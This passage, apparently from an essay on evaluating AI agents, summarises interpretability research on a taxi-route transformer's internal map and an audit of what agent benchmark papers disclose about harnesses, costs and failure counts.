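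In another case, researchers looked inside the model and found more than its behaviour had suggested. Earlier researchers had trained a model on taxi routes through Manhattan. It chose a legal turn 99% of the time, but a street map reconstructed from its routes was badly tangled, and they concluded that it was far from having learned the real map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same model and found a largely accurate map in its internal activity. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read off the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model used this information, they changed the encoded position to another intersection next to the destination. The model then made the correct move for the new position in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection instead.

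Most of the errors occurred because the model lost track of its position on the map. Its representations of intersections overlap, and the signal for its current position weakens on long routes when it is far from the destination, so it can mistake one intersection for another. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of routes with only legal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Firestone's distinction applies here because the model had the map but didn't always use it correctly.

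The result depends on how the model was trained. This model learned from random walks, but in a smaller model trained on shortest paths, the same method worked for only 12.7% of intersections. A failure in behaviour can therefore also come from a poor map.

Both studies of internals concern models rather than whole agents. An agent's procedure may be spread across the model's weights, a page of notes and a program in its library, so examining the weights might reveal only part of it. When an agent stores what it learned in its weights, a researcher could still look for a representation of the converted invoice total and alter it to see whether the decision changes. That would show whether the model uses the total, but the department would still need a test to measure how often the decisions are right.

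### Whether readers can check such a test

Readers can judge such a test only if the paper reports how the researchers ran it. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, May 2026) audited the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and WebArena, and four older non-agent benchmarks. It scored each paper's disclosure as 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five categories. The agent papers averaged 0.38 overall, and the others averaged 0.66.

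| Category | Average of the eight agent papers |
|---|---|
| Version of the benchmark, tasks used and grader | 0.56 |
| Harness and software environment | 0.44 |
| Model and its settings | 0.56 |
| Cost of running the agent | 0.00 |
| Counts of each kind of failure | 0.31 |

None of the eight papers reported the tokens, time or money that the agents used, so a reader can't tell whether two methods had the same budget. None identified the exact version of the software environment either. Some gave a name for it, but the same name can later refer to a different version, so anyone who repeats the test might get a different result without knowing why. AgentBench scored highest, at 0.70, partly because it counted each kind of failure in each environment. These counts can show whether an agent's failures are concentrated in a few families of tasks.

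The audit is small, and one person scored each paper in a single pass. Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that a second auditor could reasonably change some scores. They scored only what the papers disclosed, not whether the experiments were sound. None of their categories covers held-out tasks or freezing the agent. The audit therefore shows that readers would often lack the details to check whether a paper meets the five premises, but not how many papers meet them.

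Moghadasi and Ghaderi found missing details about how the tests were run, but no false statements. They propose that the harness save these details automatically after every run, and they provide small patches that do this for two open-source harnesses.
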